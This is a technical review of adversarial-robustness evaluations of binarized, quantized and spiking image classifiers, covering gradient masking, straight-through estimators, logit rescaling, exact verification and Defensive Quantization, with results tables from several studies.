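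The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The last column shows results with Network Jacobian Scaling. Square Attack is a score-based black-box method that tries random changes to square patches of the image.

| Network | Binary parts | No attack | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Square Attack | PGD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
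| ResNet-18 | Weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 21.45 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | None | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 1.98 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | Weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 16.67 | 0.01 |

Rescaling eliminated almost all the apparent robustness. It cut the fully binarized VGG-16's accuracy under attack from 78.01% to 0.01%, while 20 restarts of the ordinary attack only cut it to 59.26%. Tuning the step size did not bring the binary ResNet-18 networks to zero either. Rescaling also reduced three more weight-only networks to zero, from PGD accuracies of 9.11%, 26.86% and 43.14%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the better of the two scaling methods reduced the accuracy of five weight-only networks to between 0% and 2.33%.

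Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also exposes the masking. On VGG-16 with binary weights, it reduced accuracy to 1.98%, compared with 47.32% for ordinary PGD. With full binarization, the figures were 16.67% and 78.01%. Rescaling the logits made PGD the stronger attack. On the fully binarized ResNet-18, PGD was stronger even without rescaling, so an evaluator who relied on this comparison would have missed the masking there.

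Attacks that avoid the softmax give further evidence. DeepFool, which uses the logits to estimate the distance to the nearest decision boundary, reduced the accuracy of the fully binarized VGG-16 to 12.12%. A slower attack, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary, reduced it to 0.10%. Rescaling also more than halved the CLEVER robustness scores of the binary ResNet-18 networks, from 0.86 to 0.35 for binary weights and from 0.72 to 0.28 for full binarization.

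### Networks that rescaling did not break

The adversarially trained networks are a useful control, because an attack that defeated every network would be little evidence about any of them. Gupta and Ajanthan trained ResNet-18 on PGD examples at full precision and with three methods for binary weights. Rescaling lowered the full-precision network's accuracy under attack from 48.73% to 47.17%, and that of the binary networks by between 0.6 and 2 points, to between 39% and 42%. With a real defence in place, the binary networks were therefore less robust than the full-precision one. These networks are not overconfident, so there was little saturation for rescaling to remove. The average length of the full-precision network's error signal was 0.23, compared with 0.009 after ordinary training.

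The control also shows that the scale affects more than the size of the gradient. A fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 made PGD much weaker on the adversarially trained full-precision network, leaving its accuracy at 61.27%. With more than two classes, the scale also changes the gradient's direction, because it determines how the error signal is divided among the wrong classes. If the logits of two wrong classes are 10 and 12 below that of the correct class, the closer one receives 88% of the signal. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gaps shrink to 1 and 1.2, and the split is 55% to 45%.

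Binarizing every layer works poorly on a dataset as large as ImageNet, so designers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors to the layers in between. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in these networks, and ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. This agrees with the MNIST result, where a learned scalar removed the masking, but the scaling factors may not be the only reason. Saturation also seems to be rare on ImageNet even at full precision, judging by the count of very small gradients.

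### Is the straight-through estimator to blame?

In networks that binarize only their weights, ordinary backpropagation gives the exact input gradient, apart from numerical rounding, so an attacker doesn't need an STE. These networks still kept 9% to 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Neither the quantizer's zero derivative nor an inaccurate substitute for it can explain that remaining accuracy.

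The apparent robustness did not require a particular method of learning binary weights either. In an earlier version of their paper, Gupta and Ajanthan compared four such methods, and all four produced networks that looked more robust than full-precision ones. One of the methods, ProxQuant, needs no surrogate gradient during training.

Their measurements also show the gradient disappearing. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the vector of gradient signs has a length of about 55 if no entry is zero. For the weight-only ResNet-18 the average length was 43.9, which implies that between 21% and 37% of the entries were exactly zero. After rescaling, the length was 55. An attack using a different loss, which depends on ratios of logit differences and so does not change with their scale, reduced the same network's accuracy to 0% without rescaling.

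In the fully binarized networks, the sign functions lie between the input and the output, so it matters how the attack differentiated them. The paper says that these networks were trained with the STE but does not describe the attack's backward pass, and Gupta's guide to the published code, *attack bnn*, does not mention it either. The attack must have used some surrogate, because the exact derivative would have made the Jacobian zero, and rescaling by $\beta$ could not have worked. The fully binarized ResNet-18's Jacobian in fact had an average singular value of 1.11 before rescaling.

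An attacker can use a surrogate without choosing to, for example by running ordinary PGD code on a model that still contains the stop-gradient expression. The binary-layer code in *Reproduction of Probabilistic binary neural networks* has the same effect, because it applies the sign function to the input's stored values, outside PyTorch's automatic differentiation.

Rescaling changed only the loss, not the surrogate, so the result on the fully binarized VGG-16 is strong evidence that the surrogate was good enough. A more accurate surrogate might also have helped the original attack, but it could hardly improve on the rescaled attack, which left only 0.01% of images correctly classified.

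Saturation explains the results for the fully binarized ResNet-18 less well. Its gradient had essentially no zero entries, and its average error signal was about as large as the full-precision network's, yet its accuracy under PGD was 8.57%, which rescaling reduced to 0.03%. With the loss that ignores the scale of the logits, accuracy was 4.57%. Rescaling may have helped here by changing the gradient's direction as well as restoring its size. Either way, the loss caused most of the gap.

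Networks also keep more accuracy under attack when the limit applies to the overall size of the perturbation (the $\ell_2$ norm) instead of to each pixel. With the better of the two scaling methods, weight-only networks kept at most 0.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the four fully binarized ones kept 0.49%, 2.33%, 3.72% and 6.68%. The experiment can't show whether rounded activations make the images still classified correctly harder to attack, or whether the surrogate gradient points in the wrong direction for them.

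*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* also reports results that saturation does not explain. The Carlini–Wagner attack compares logits directly, so a saturated softmax should not stop it. But after 1,000 iterations, the plain binary network, with no random weights, kept 19% accuracy, while the full-precision networks had long been at zero. Galloway and colleagues attribute the binary advantage to discontinuous gradients. To illustrate this, they trained tiny networks to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With a binarized middle layer, the derivative of the output had sharp edges and peaked at about 0.06, compared with about 6.7 at full precision. With twice as many hidden units, the derivative almost disappeared. An inaccurate surrogate may therefore have mattered on MNIST, though it hardly mattered in Gupta and Ajanthan's tests with the max-norm limit.

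Those tests also required only a rough surrogate gradient, because an undefended CIFAR-10 network has adversarial examples in many directions within 8 pixel levels. The choice of surrogate had a larger effect in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), which studied adversarially trained networks and found that PGD overstated their robustness.

### Later comparisons

Later work does not always find that binary networks look more robust. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared seven binarization methods with a full-precision ResNet-18 under ten attacks, dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its ordinary accuracy. The table shows some of the results as percentages, with the range across the seven binary networks.

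| Dataset | Attack | Max-norm limit | Full precision | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.03 | 56.68 | 14.54–43.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.03 | 7.87 | 0.00–4.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Evolutionary (black-box) | 0.03 | 37.79 | 78.51–81.66 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0.003 | 13.96 | 22.01–47.66 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 0.003 | 2.46 | 5.72–26.33 |

On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues' white-box results are the reverse of Gupta and Ajanthan's. One possible reason is that their full-precision network had masked gradients. FGSM left it with 57% of its accuracy, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan's full-precision ResNet-18 kept 7.62% under nearly the same perturbation limit. Zhao and colleagues did not run an attack with rescaled logits, which would have settled whether masking was the reason.

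The black-box evolutionary attack uses only the predicted label, so saturation can't affect it. Its failure still doesn't show that the binary networks are robust, because PGD, at the same perturbation limit, fooled the same networks on more than 95% of the images they had classified correctly. The evolutionary attack, limited to 10,000 queries, missed adversarial examples that PGD could find.

On ImageNet, the binary networks kept more of their accuracy than the full-precision one under every white-box attack. At the more common perturbation limit of 0.03, their accuracy fell to zero, which agrees with Gupta and Ajanthan's finding that ordinary attacks succeed there. The advantage at smaller limits may be real, since it also appeared under the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the original binarization method kept 68% of its accuracy and full precision kept 27%. But these percentages are accuracy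 under attack divided by ordinary accuracy, which can make a weaker classifier look more robust if the images it gets right are the easiest ones.

Zhao and colleagues trace the reversal between the datasets partly to the amount of training data. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the full-precision network was more robust to PGD when trained on 6,000 images per class, but the binary network was more robust when trained on 1,200. Shrinking both networks to an eighth of their width also put the binary network ahead, while changing the image resolution did not. All of these experiments used ordinary PGD, so they can't distinguish a change in robustness from a change in saturation.

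*Securing LLMs in the Wild* still gives the older explanation, that rounding has a zero derivative. It recommends black-box search, transfer attacks and averaging over random draws. It doesn't list surrogate gradients, which directly address the zero derivative, or rescaled logits, which broke the binary networks on CIFAR-10.

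## How much does a straight-through attack miss?

An attack that uses the STE can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit, or because the surrogate gradient misdirected the search. Attacks that don't use a surrogate gradient help distinguish these cases. On small networks, an exact solver can either find an adversarial example for each image or prove that none exists. In adversarially trained BNNs checked this way, PGD with a surrogate gradient missed between 30% and 66% of the vulnerable images. But PGD also missed up to two thirds of the vulnerable images on a full-precision network, where the gradient is exact, so the surrogate can't fully explain the misses.

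### Exact attacks on small networks

Khalil and colleagues wrote the attack on a BNN as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the changes to the pixels, each between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The constraints reproduce the network's forward pass. If $a$ is the weighted sum entering a unit, and $h$ is 1 when the unit outputs +1 and 0 when it outputs −1, then

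$$a \leq U h, \qquad a \geq L\,(1-h),$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest values that $a$ can take. Suppose these are −7 and 5. If $a = 3$, the first constraint requires $h$ to be at least 0.6, so it must be 1. If $a = -2$, the second constraint forces $h$ to 0. The program maximizes the logit of a chosen wrong class minus the logit of the predicted class. A positive maximum gives an adversarial example, and a negative one proves that no permitted change can lift that class above the predicted one.

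Khalil and colleagues compared the program with an iterative version of FGSM that used the slope of the clipped identity to maximize the same difference of logits. This objective bypasses the softmax, so saturation cannot explain any failures. The networks had two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 units and classified MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. On the smallest networks, where the solver found the true optimum, FGSM changed clearly fewer predictions than was possible. They call such attacks severely suboptimal, though they show the success rates only in bar charts.

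They blame the surrogate and cite a plot of a BNN against its differentiable substitute. But that plot compares outputs, not gradients, and FGSM could instead have stopped at a local optimum, which happens with exact gradients too. The paper is also unclear about whether the attack used the substitute network in the forward pass. If it did, the attack was weaker than a true STE attack.

Exact solving soon becomes too slow. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the solver averaged 27 seconds per image for two layers of 100 units and 777 seconds for two layers of 200. At larger limits, most runs reached the 1,800-second cutoff. Khalil and colleagues say this is largely because such solvers begin by letting $h$ take fractional values. In the example above, a sum of 0.5 then allows any $h$ from 0.1 to 1, so the unit's output could be anything from −0.8 to +1. Solving this simplified problem therefore gives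 little information about the real one.

Their faster method, IProp, works backward through the network one layer at a time:

1. Find the ideal output of each unit in the last hidden layer, which is +1 if the unit favours the wrong class over the predicted one and −1 if it does the opposite.
2. Set as targets the units that already have their ideal output, plus a small random sample of the others.
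3. For each earlier layer in turn, solve a small integer program for the outputs that achieve the most targets in the next layer. Among equally good solutions, prefer the one closest to the current outputs.
4. Solve for a permitted change to the pixels that achieves the most targets in the first layer.
5. Run the real network on the result, keep the change if it improves the objective, and repeat.

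With three minutes per image, IProp outperformed FGSM at nearly all the network sizes and limits tested. FGSM improved little after the first 30 seconds. But IProp's success rate could rise significantly when it started from a perturbation that FGSM had found in five seconds. The surrogate gradient therefore seems to have provided useful starting points for IProp's discrete search.

### Attacks that estimate the gradient

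Bernhard and colleagues tested larger networks, with six convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They rounded weights and activations to between 1 and 4 bits but left the input and last layers at full precision. The table shows the share of images the networks classified correctly.

| Attack | Source of the gradient | Full precision, CIFAR-10 | 1 bit, CIFAR-10 | 2 bits, CIFAR-10 | 4 bits, CIFAR-10 | 1 bit, SVHN |
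|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| FGSM | Backpropagation | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| BIM | Backpropagation | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Backpropagation | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| SPSA | Changes in the output | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| ZOO | Changes in the output | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

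BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without a random start. FGSM, BIM and SPSA could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. Carlini–Wagner and ZOO have no fixed limit and look for the smallest change that works. Backpropagation through the quantized networks used the STE.

ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) estimates the slope for one pixel at a time by moving it up and down by a small constant $h$:

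$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $g$ is the attack's objective and $e_i$ selects pixel $i$. If no unit crosses a rounding threshold, the two outputs are equal and the estimate is zero. If one does cross, the estimate can be as large as 100 for $h = 0.001$ and a jump of 0.2 in the objective, even if the average slope over a longer distance is small. The STE gives a moderate slope in both cases. When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights, ZOO reduced accuracy to zero at every precision, which confirms that the rounded activations were the obstacle.

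SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) also uses finite differences, but it moves all the pixels at once, each up or down at random. If $v$ is the vector of random signs, one estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{f(x + \delta v) - f(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\; v,$$

and the attack averages over many draws of $v$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 3,072 colour values moving together, some units are likely to cross a threshold on each trial. The average then reflects the broad slope of the staircase rather than the flat step under the starting point.

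Bernhard and colleagues attribute the masking partly to the STE, but in their comparison of Carlini–Wagner with ZOO, the STE overcame the masking that rounded activations cause. The two attacks had the same number of iterations and the same learning rate, and they minimize almost the same objective. ZOO uses log-probabilities where Carlini–Wagner uses logits, but the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. The main difference is therefore the source of the gradient, which is the STE for Carlini–Wagner and finite differences for ZOO. Accuracy under attack was 0.11 at 1 bit and 0.06 at 2 bits with the STE, compared with 0.56 and 0.83 with finite differences.

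Their evidence against the STE is that when ZOO did succeed on the 1-bit network, its perturbations were much smaller, averaging 0.10 in $\ell_2$ length, compared with 0.78 for Carlini–Wagner. They conclude that ZOO estimated the gradient better on those images. But each average covers only the images on which that attack succeeded. ZOO succeeded on fewer, and probably on those that needed the least change, so a fair comparison would use the same images for both attacks.

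The BIM result is more worrying. On the 1-bit CIFAR-10 network, BIM reduced accuracy only to 0.66, while SPSA reduced it to 0.16 with the same perturbation limit, so BIM missed adversarial examples for about half of the images. BIM also did no better than the one-step FGSM, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) ran PGD and SPSA on 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers, none described as quantized. There, by contrast, SPSA never beat PGD by more than two percentage points at nearly the same limit, even on networks whose gradients were masked for other reasons.

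The gap between BIM and SPSA still doesn't measure the surrogate's error, because the attacks differ in two other ways. BIM uses the cross-entropy loss, which can saturate, while SPSA uses the difference of logits. BIM also took 100 steps of 0.0003, so a pixel could reach the limit of 0.03 only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. BIM's successful perturbations averaged 1.01 in length, compared with 1.65 for FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full amount.

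The success of Carlini–Wagner also doesn't prove that the surrogate was good enough within BIM's limit. The attack's successful perturbations on this network changed the most altered pixel by 0.08 on average, nearly three times that limit. The missing experiment is BIM with the same STE and limit but with rescaled logits. Rescaling let PGD break almost every image in Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binarized CIFAR-10 networks.

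### Transfer attacks and mixed-precision ensembles

Bernhard and colleagues also computed perturbations on one network and applied them to another. On the 1-bit CIFAR-10 network, FGSM and BIM examples from the full-precision network left accuracy at 0.58 and 0.64, compared with 0.66 for each direct attack. On SVHN, the transferred attacks left accuracy 15 and 8 points lower than the direct ones. Both methods thus worked better with the full-precision network's gradients than with the binarized network's own, which is another sign of gradient masking.

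Attacks barely transferred in the opposite direction. BIM examples from the 1-bit network lowered the full-precision network's accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.88. SPSA examples lowered it to 0.81, although SPSA doesn't use the STE and had fooled the 1-bit network on most images, so a bad surrogate gradient can't be the only reason for weak transfer. Fully binarized and full-precision networks seem to be vulnerable in different directions, and Bernhard and colleagues found that their input gradients were nearly perpendicular. Much of this difference comes from rounding the activations. BIM examples from the full-precision network cut accuracy to 0.28 on a network with 1-bit weights and ordinary activations, but only to 0.64 when the activations were binary too.

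These results conflict with the claim in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that transfer attacks are often more successful against quantized targets than against dense ones. On BIM examples made with the full-precision network, the four fully quantized CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies between 0.26 and 0.64, while the source network's accuracy was 0.07. A second full-precision network would be a fairer comparison than the source, but these figures don't suggest that quantized targets are easier to attack.

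Weak transfer suggests combining networks of different precisions as a defence, so that a perturbation that fools one fails on the others. Bernhard and colleagues let five networks vote and rejected an image unless enough of them agreed. The ensemble still made a prediction for 87% of clean images. Of the Carlini–Wagner examples computed on the full-precision network, it rejected or correctly classified 60% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on SVHN. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model.

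*EMPIR* (2020) made a stronger claim for a similar ensemble, meant to combine the accuracy of full-precision networks with the supposed robustness of low-precision ones. It reported significant gains on three image benchmarks under four attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense by attacking the networks' average class probabilities, which change smoothly, unlike a majority vote. The original evaluation already used a substitute gradient for the quantizers, so the apparent robustness came from a weak attack on the ensemble, not from a failure to differentiate the rounding.

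### Networks whose robustness is known exactly

When an attack fails, we can tell whether it missed an adversarial example only by using another method to check whether one exists. BNNs are unusually well suited to such checks because their arithmetic reduces to counting. For example, a unit might have weights +1, −1 and +1 and output +1 when its weighted sum is at least 1. Each input is ±1, and it adds 1 to the sum if it matches the sign of its weight and subtracts 1 otherwise. With $k$ matches the sum is $2k - 3$, so the unit outputs +1 exactly when at least two inputs match.

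In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues translated such conditions into a Boolean formula that is true only for an adversarial example. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then either finds an example or proves that none exists. Their MNIST network had four hidden layers, one of 200 units and three of 100, and its formulas averaged 1.4 million variables. Within 300 seconds per image, the solver reached an answer for 180 of 200 images when each pixel could change by one grey level, and for 191 when it could change by five. The researchers ran no gradient attacks on these networks, so their results don't show how many vulnerable images such an attack would miss.

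*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* allows that comparison. Jia and Rinard built a SAT solver that handles counting conditions directly. They trained convolutional BNNs against PGD with a surrogate gradient, then tested them with both 100-step PGD and the solver.

On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, Jia and Rinard's smaller network classified 94.31% of test images correctly without an attack, 80.70% under PGD and 66.42% under the best possible attack. An attacker could make the network misclassify another 27.89% of the images, and PGD missed just over half of these (14.28% of all test images). The table gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed for each network at the limits used in training. The full-precision figures come from another group's networks, which Jia and Rinard used for comparison, and are ranges because the solver sometimes ran out of time.

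| Dataset and limit | Missed, small BNN | Missed, large BNN | Missed, small full-precision network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 51% | 66% | 17–18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 51% | 55% | 66–68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37% | 46% | 16–26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30% | 31% | 23–32% |

PGD missed more on the BNNs in two of the four settings, about the same in one and less in the other. Surrogate gradients probably add to the misses, but exact gradients don't prevent them. Adversarial training is probably another cause, because it removes the adversarial examples that PGD can find and leaves the rest. These shares therefore don't apply to undefended networks, where adversarial examples are easier to find.

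The largest gap appeared when Jia and Rinard tested a network beyond the limit it was trained for. A large MNIST network trained at 0.1 kept 86.98% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, but its exact robust accuracy was 40.14%, so PGD missed nearly four in five of the vulnerable images. PGD can also rank networks wrongly. At a limit of 0.1, the small network trained at 0.1 had higher accuracy under PGD than the one trained at 0.3 (93.47% compared with 91.74%), but lower exact robust accuracy (89.29% compared with 90.24%).

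Some of PGD's misses may come from coarse rounding of the input image, which ordinary BNNs don't have. Jia and Rinard added it to simplify the formulas, with steps of 0.61 on MNIST and 0.064 on CIFAR-10. These steps are slightly more than twice the largest perturbation, so a pixel can change by at most one level, and many can't change level at all. The STE still assigns a gradient to the pixels that can't change.

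The networks are also small. The smaller one has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 channels, and a hidden layer of 100 units. The larger one has four convolutional layers and two hidden layers of 512 units each. Even at this size, the networks had to be trained in a way that made them easier to check. On CIFAR-10, a penalty on the counting thresholds reduced the large network's average solving time from 206 seconds to 0.009, but also reduced its ordinary accuracy from 53.91% to 35.17%. Rescaled PGD succeeded on binarized CIFAR-10 networks with nearly 90% accuracy, but no comparable ground truth exists for those networks.

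Verification has since extended to networks with more bits. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) models the integer arithmetic that PyTorch and TensorFlow use. Its method first searches for an adversarial example and runs an integer-program solver only if that search fails. This combination could measure how often attacks miss adversarial examples at 8 bits, as Jia and Rinard's solver does at 1 bit.

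### Does the choice of surrogate matter?

Jia and Rinard began their search for a better surrogate after noticing that BNNs trained with the clipped STE had high accuracy under PGD and low exact accuracy. They replaced the clipped slope with that of a tanh function of the unit's input $r$,

$$1 - \tanh^2(\alpha r),$$

which is never zero. With $\alpha = 1$, a unit whose input is 1.5 receives 18% of the gradient instead of none. In an adaptive version, they chose $\alpha$ during training to make PGD as successful as possible. The table compares large CIFAR-10 networks at a limit of 8/255, each trained and attacked with the same surrogate.

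| Surrogate | No attack | PGD | Exact | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped identity | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% | 48% |
| Tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% | 43% |
| Adaptive tanh | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% | 31% |

Under PGD alone, the three networks are within about two points of one another, but the exact results show that the adaptive surrogate nearly doubled robust accuracy. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered a great deal for adversarial training, which can only teach a network to resist the examples that the attack finds. However, each row describes a different network from a single training run, so the table doesn't isolate the surrogate's effect on the attack. Jia and Rinard give one direct comparison, in which switching PGD from the clipped identity to tanh on a small network raised the attack's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%. That gain is far smaller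 than the gain from rescaling the logits of overconfident networks.

Spiking neural networks have the same problem. A spiking neuron sums its inputs over time into a membrane potential and emits a pulse when that potential crosses a threshold. The pulse is all or nothing, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and both training and gradient attacks need a surrogate derivative. An attacker can't tell from a finished network which surrogate its designers used, because the network doesn't use the surrogate to compute its outputs. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) therefore proposes an attack surrogate that adapts to the membrane potential.

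Even an attacker who knows the training surrogate may do better with another. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that the common practice of reusing the training surrogate can make attacks ineffective and give a false sense of security. It runs each attack with several surrogates, counts the network as fooled if any of them succeeds, and reports that this makes attacks significantly more effective. Athalye and colleagues likewise advise combining attacks by taking the best one for each image instead of the one with the best average. If two surrogates each fool six images out of ten but together fool nine, robust accuracy is at most 10%, rather than the 40% measured with either alone. Extra attempts help any attack, so a fair test would compare several surrogates with a single surrogate given the same number of attempts from different starting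 points.

The training method can affect the gradient too. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found obfuscated gradients in networks trained by local rules, which don't propagate the error backward through the whole network. To get around this, it proposes a hybrid attack that takes the gradient from a separate surrogate model.

Some recent defences change how close neurons are to their thresholds, which makes the choice of surrogate especially important. *MPD-SGR* (2025) moves membrane potentials out of the range in which the surrogate's slope is nonzero, and *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) targets neurons close to the threshold because they are the most sensitive. Suppose the surrogate has a slope of 1 within 0.5 of the threshold and 0 elsewhere. If a defence moves a neuron from 0.4 below the threshold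 to 0.6 below, an attacker must push it 50% further to make it fire, which is a real gain. But the surrogate's slope at that neuron also falls from 1 to 0, so an attack that uses this surrogate would exaggerate the gain. An attack with a wider surrogate would help separate the two effects.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) also links robustness to gradients, in this case input gradients with many zero entries. It measures the length of these gradients to rule out masking. That check can detect a gradient that has vanished, but not one that points in a useless direction.

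## Do networks of 2 to 8 bits show false robustness?

Most deployed networks use more than one bit, and the evidence for false robustness is weaker at those precisions. On 8-bit networks, attacks using the STE have worked about as well as exact-gradient attacks on full-precision networks. Several studies found gradient masking at 2 to 4 bits, but in the clearest case the likely cause was the activation function rather than the rounding. Some 8-bit networks on microcontrollers have also looked robust, mainly against attacks that depend on small changes in the network's output.

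### Ordinary quantization and error amplification

Lin and colleagues rounded the activations of a 28-layer Wide ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10. The network used ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6. They attacked it with FGSM, using the STE to pass gradients through the quantizers and changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Activation bits | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under FGSM |
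|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |

The quantized networks kept less accuracy than the full-precision one, even at 5 bits, where ordinary accuracy had barely changed. If the STE had hidden many adversarial examples, the quantized networks should have kept more. PGD left the full-precision network with only 1% accuracy at the same limit, so nearly all the images already had adversarial examples. The table therefore shows that quantization made the network easier to fool in a single step, but it can't show that many more images had adversarial examples.

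Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to error amplification. With 3 bits, ReLU6 activations round to eight levels between 0 and 6, about 0.86 apart, so values below about 0.43 round to 0. If an attack raises an activation from 0.30 to 0.35, it still rounds to 0 and the perturbation disappears. If the attack raises it to 0.50, it rounds to 0.86, so rounding turns a change of 0.20 into one more than four times as large.

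To measure this effect, they compared the activations $A$ for a clean image with the activations $A'$ for its adversarial version:

$$D = \frac{\|A - A'\|_2}{\|A\|_2}$$

After the first layer, 3-bit rounding reduced this distance when the attack changed pixels by up to about 3 grey levels, and increased it for larger attacks. Perturbations also grow as they pass through the layers, so a change initially small enough for rounding to erase can become large enough for rounding to magnify. The growth was greater with fewer bits. This would explain why rounding the input image can remove some perturbations while rounding the hidden layers magnifies them.

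### A remedy and its tests

Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, tries to keep perturbations small in every layer. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. In a simple chain of layers these factors multiply, so 28 layers with a constant of 1.2 could enlarge a perturbation by up to 165 times. Defensive Quantization adds a penalty to the training loss,

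$$\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_l \|W_l^\top W_l - I\|^2,$$

where $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the penalty is zero, the matrices preserve distances. It doesn't bound the quantizers, since a tiny change can still push a value over a threshold and move it by a full step.

With $\beta = 0.001$, networks with 1 to 5 bits kept between 49.8% and 51.8% accuracy under FGSM. The full-precision network trained with the penalty kept 49.1%, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

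Lin and colleagues also ran PGD, but mostly on networks with 1-bit activations and a slightly larger penalty. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at the same limit of 8. For the transferred attack, they computed the perturbations on a separate VGG-16 network.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Ordinary, with Defensive Quantization | 53% | 4% | 50% |
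| Against PGD | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| Against PGD, with Defensive Quantization | 53% | 50% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, Defensive Quantization added 14 points under FGSM but only 3 under PGD, and it made the network more vulnerable to transferred PGD. That last result contradicts the paper's statement that the method consistently improves black-box robustness. With adversarial training, the method added 6 points under PGD. This gain may be real, but PGD took only 10 steps at this limit, and a longer attack with several restarts would be a stricter test. White-box PGD was stronger than transferred PGD in all four cases, so the results don't show one sign of gradient masking, which is a transferred attack that outperforms a white-box one.

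### When the activation function hides the gradient

In *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) proposed quantized activations as a defence. Their networks pass each activation through a tanh function, which squeezes it into the range −1 to 1, and then round it. After training against PGD, a ResNet-18 with 2-bit activations had 70.51% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.70% for full precision. A version that also trained the rounding thresholds reached 79.83%.

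Rakin and colleagues' results contain several warning signs of gradient masking. The network that kept 79.83% accuracy under the multi-step attack fell to 76.37% under FGSM, so one step worked better than several. A 2-bit network of the same kind fell to about 60% accuracy on perturbations transferred from a VGG-16. The finite-difference attack ZOO fooled the full-precision network on 81.75% of the images and the quantized networks on none. Rakin and colleagues counted this as a successful defence, although they wrote that ZOO failed because quantization prevented it from approximating the gradient.

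Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a network with ReLU6 in place of tanh. They trained all three networks against PGD, and both quantized ones had 2 bits. The black-box attack again used perturbations from a separate VGG-16.

| Network | No attack | White-box PGD | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Tanh, 2 bits | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
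| ReLU6, 2 bits | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network kept more accuracy under the white-box attack than under the black-box one, so its gradients were misleading. The ReLU6 network, which has the same number of levels, did not keep more accuracy under the white-box attack. Rounding to 2 bits is therefore not enough to cause this gradient masking, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the tanh.

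The shape of the tanh suggests how. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0, but only 0.01 at 3 and 0.0002 at 5. The STE replaces the quantizer's derivative, while backpropagation still multiplies by the tanh's own slope, so very little gradient gets past a unit with a large input. Training against PGD may encourage such inputs, because a network that weakens the attack also gets easier training examples. ReLU6 has flat regions too, but its slope is 1 everywhere between them. (Jia and Rinard's tanh surrogate for binary networks was different, because it only replaced the slope of the sign function in the backward pass.)

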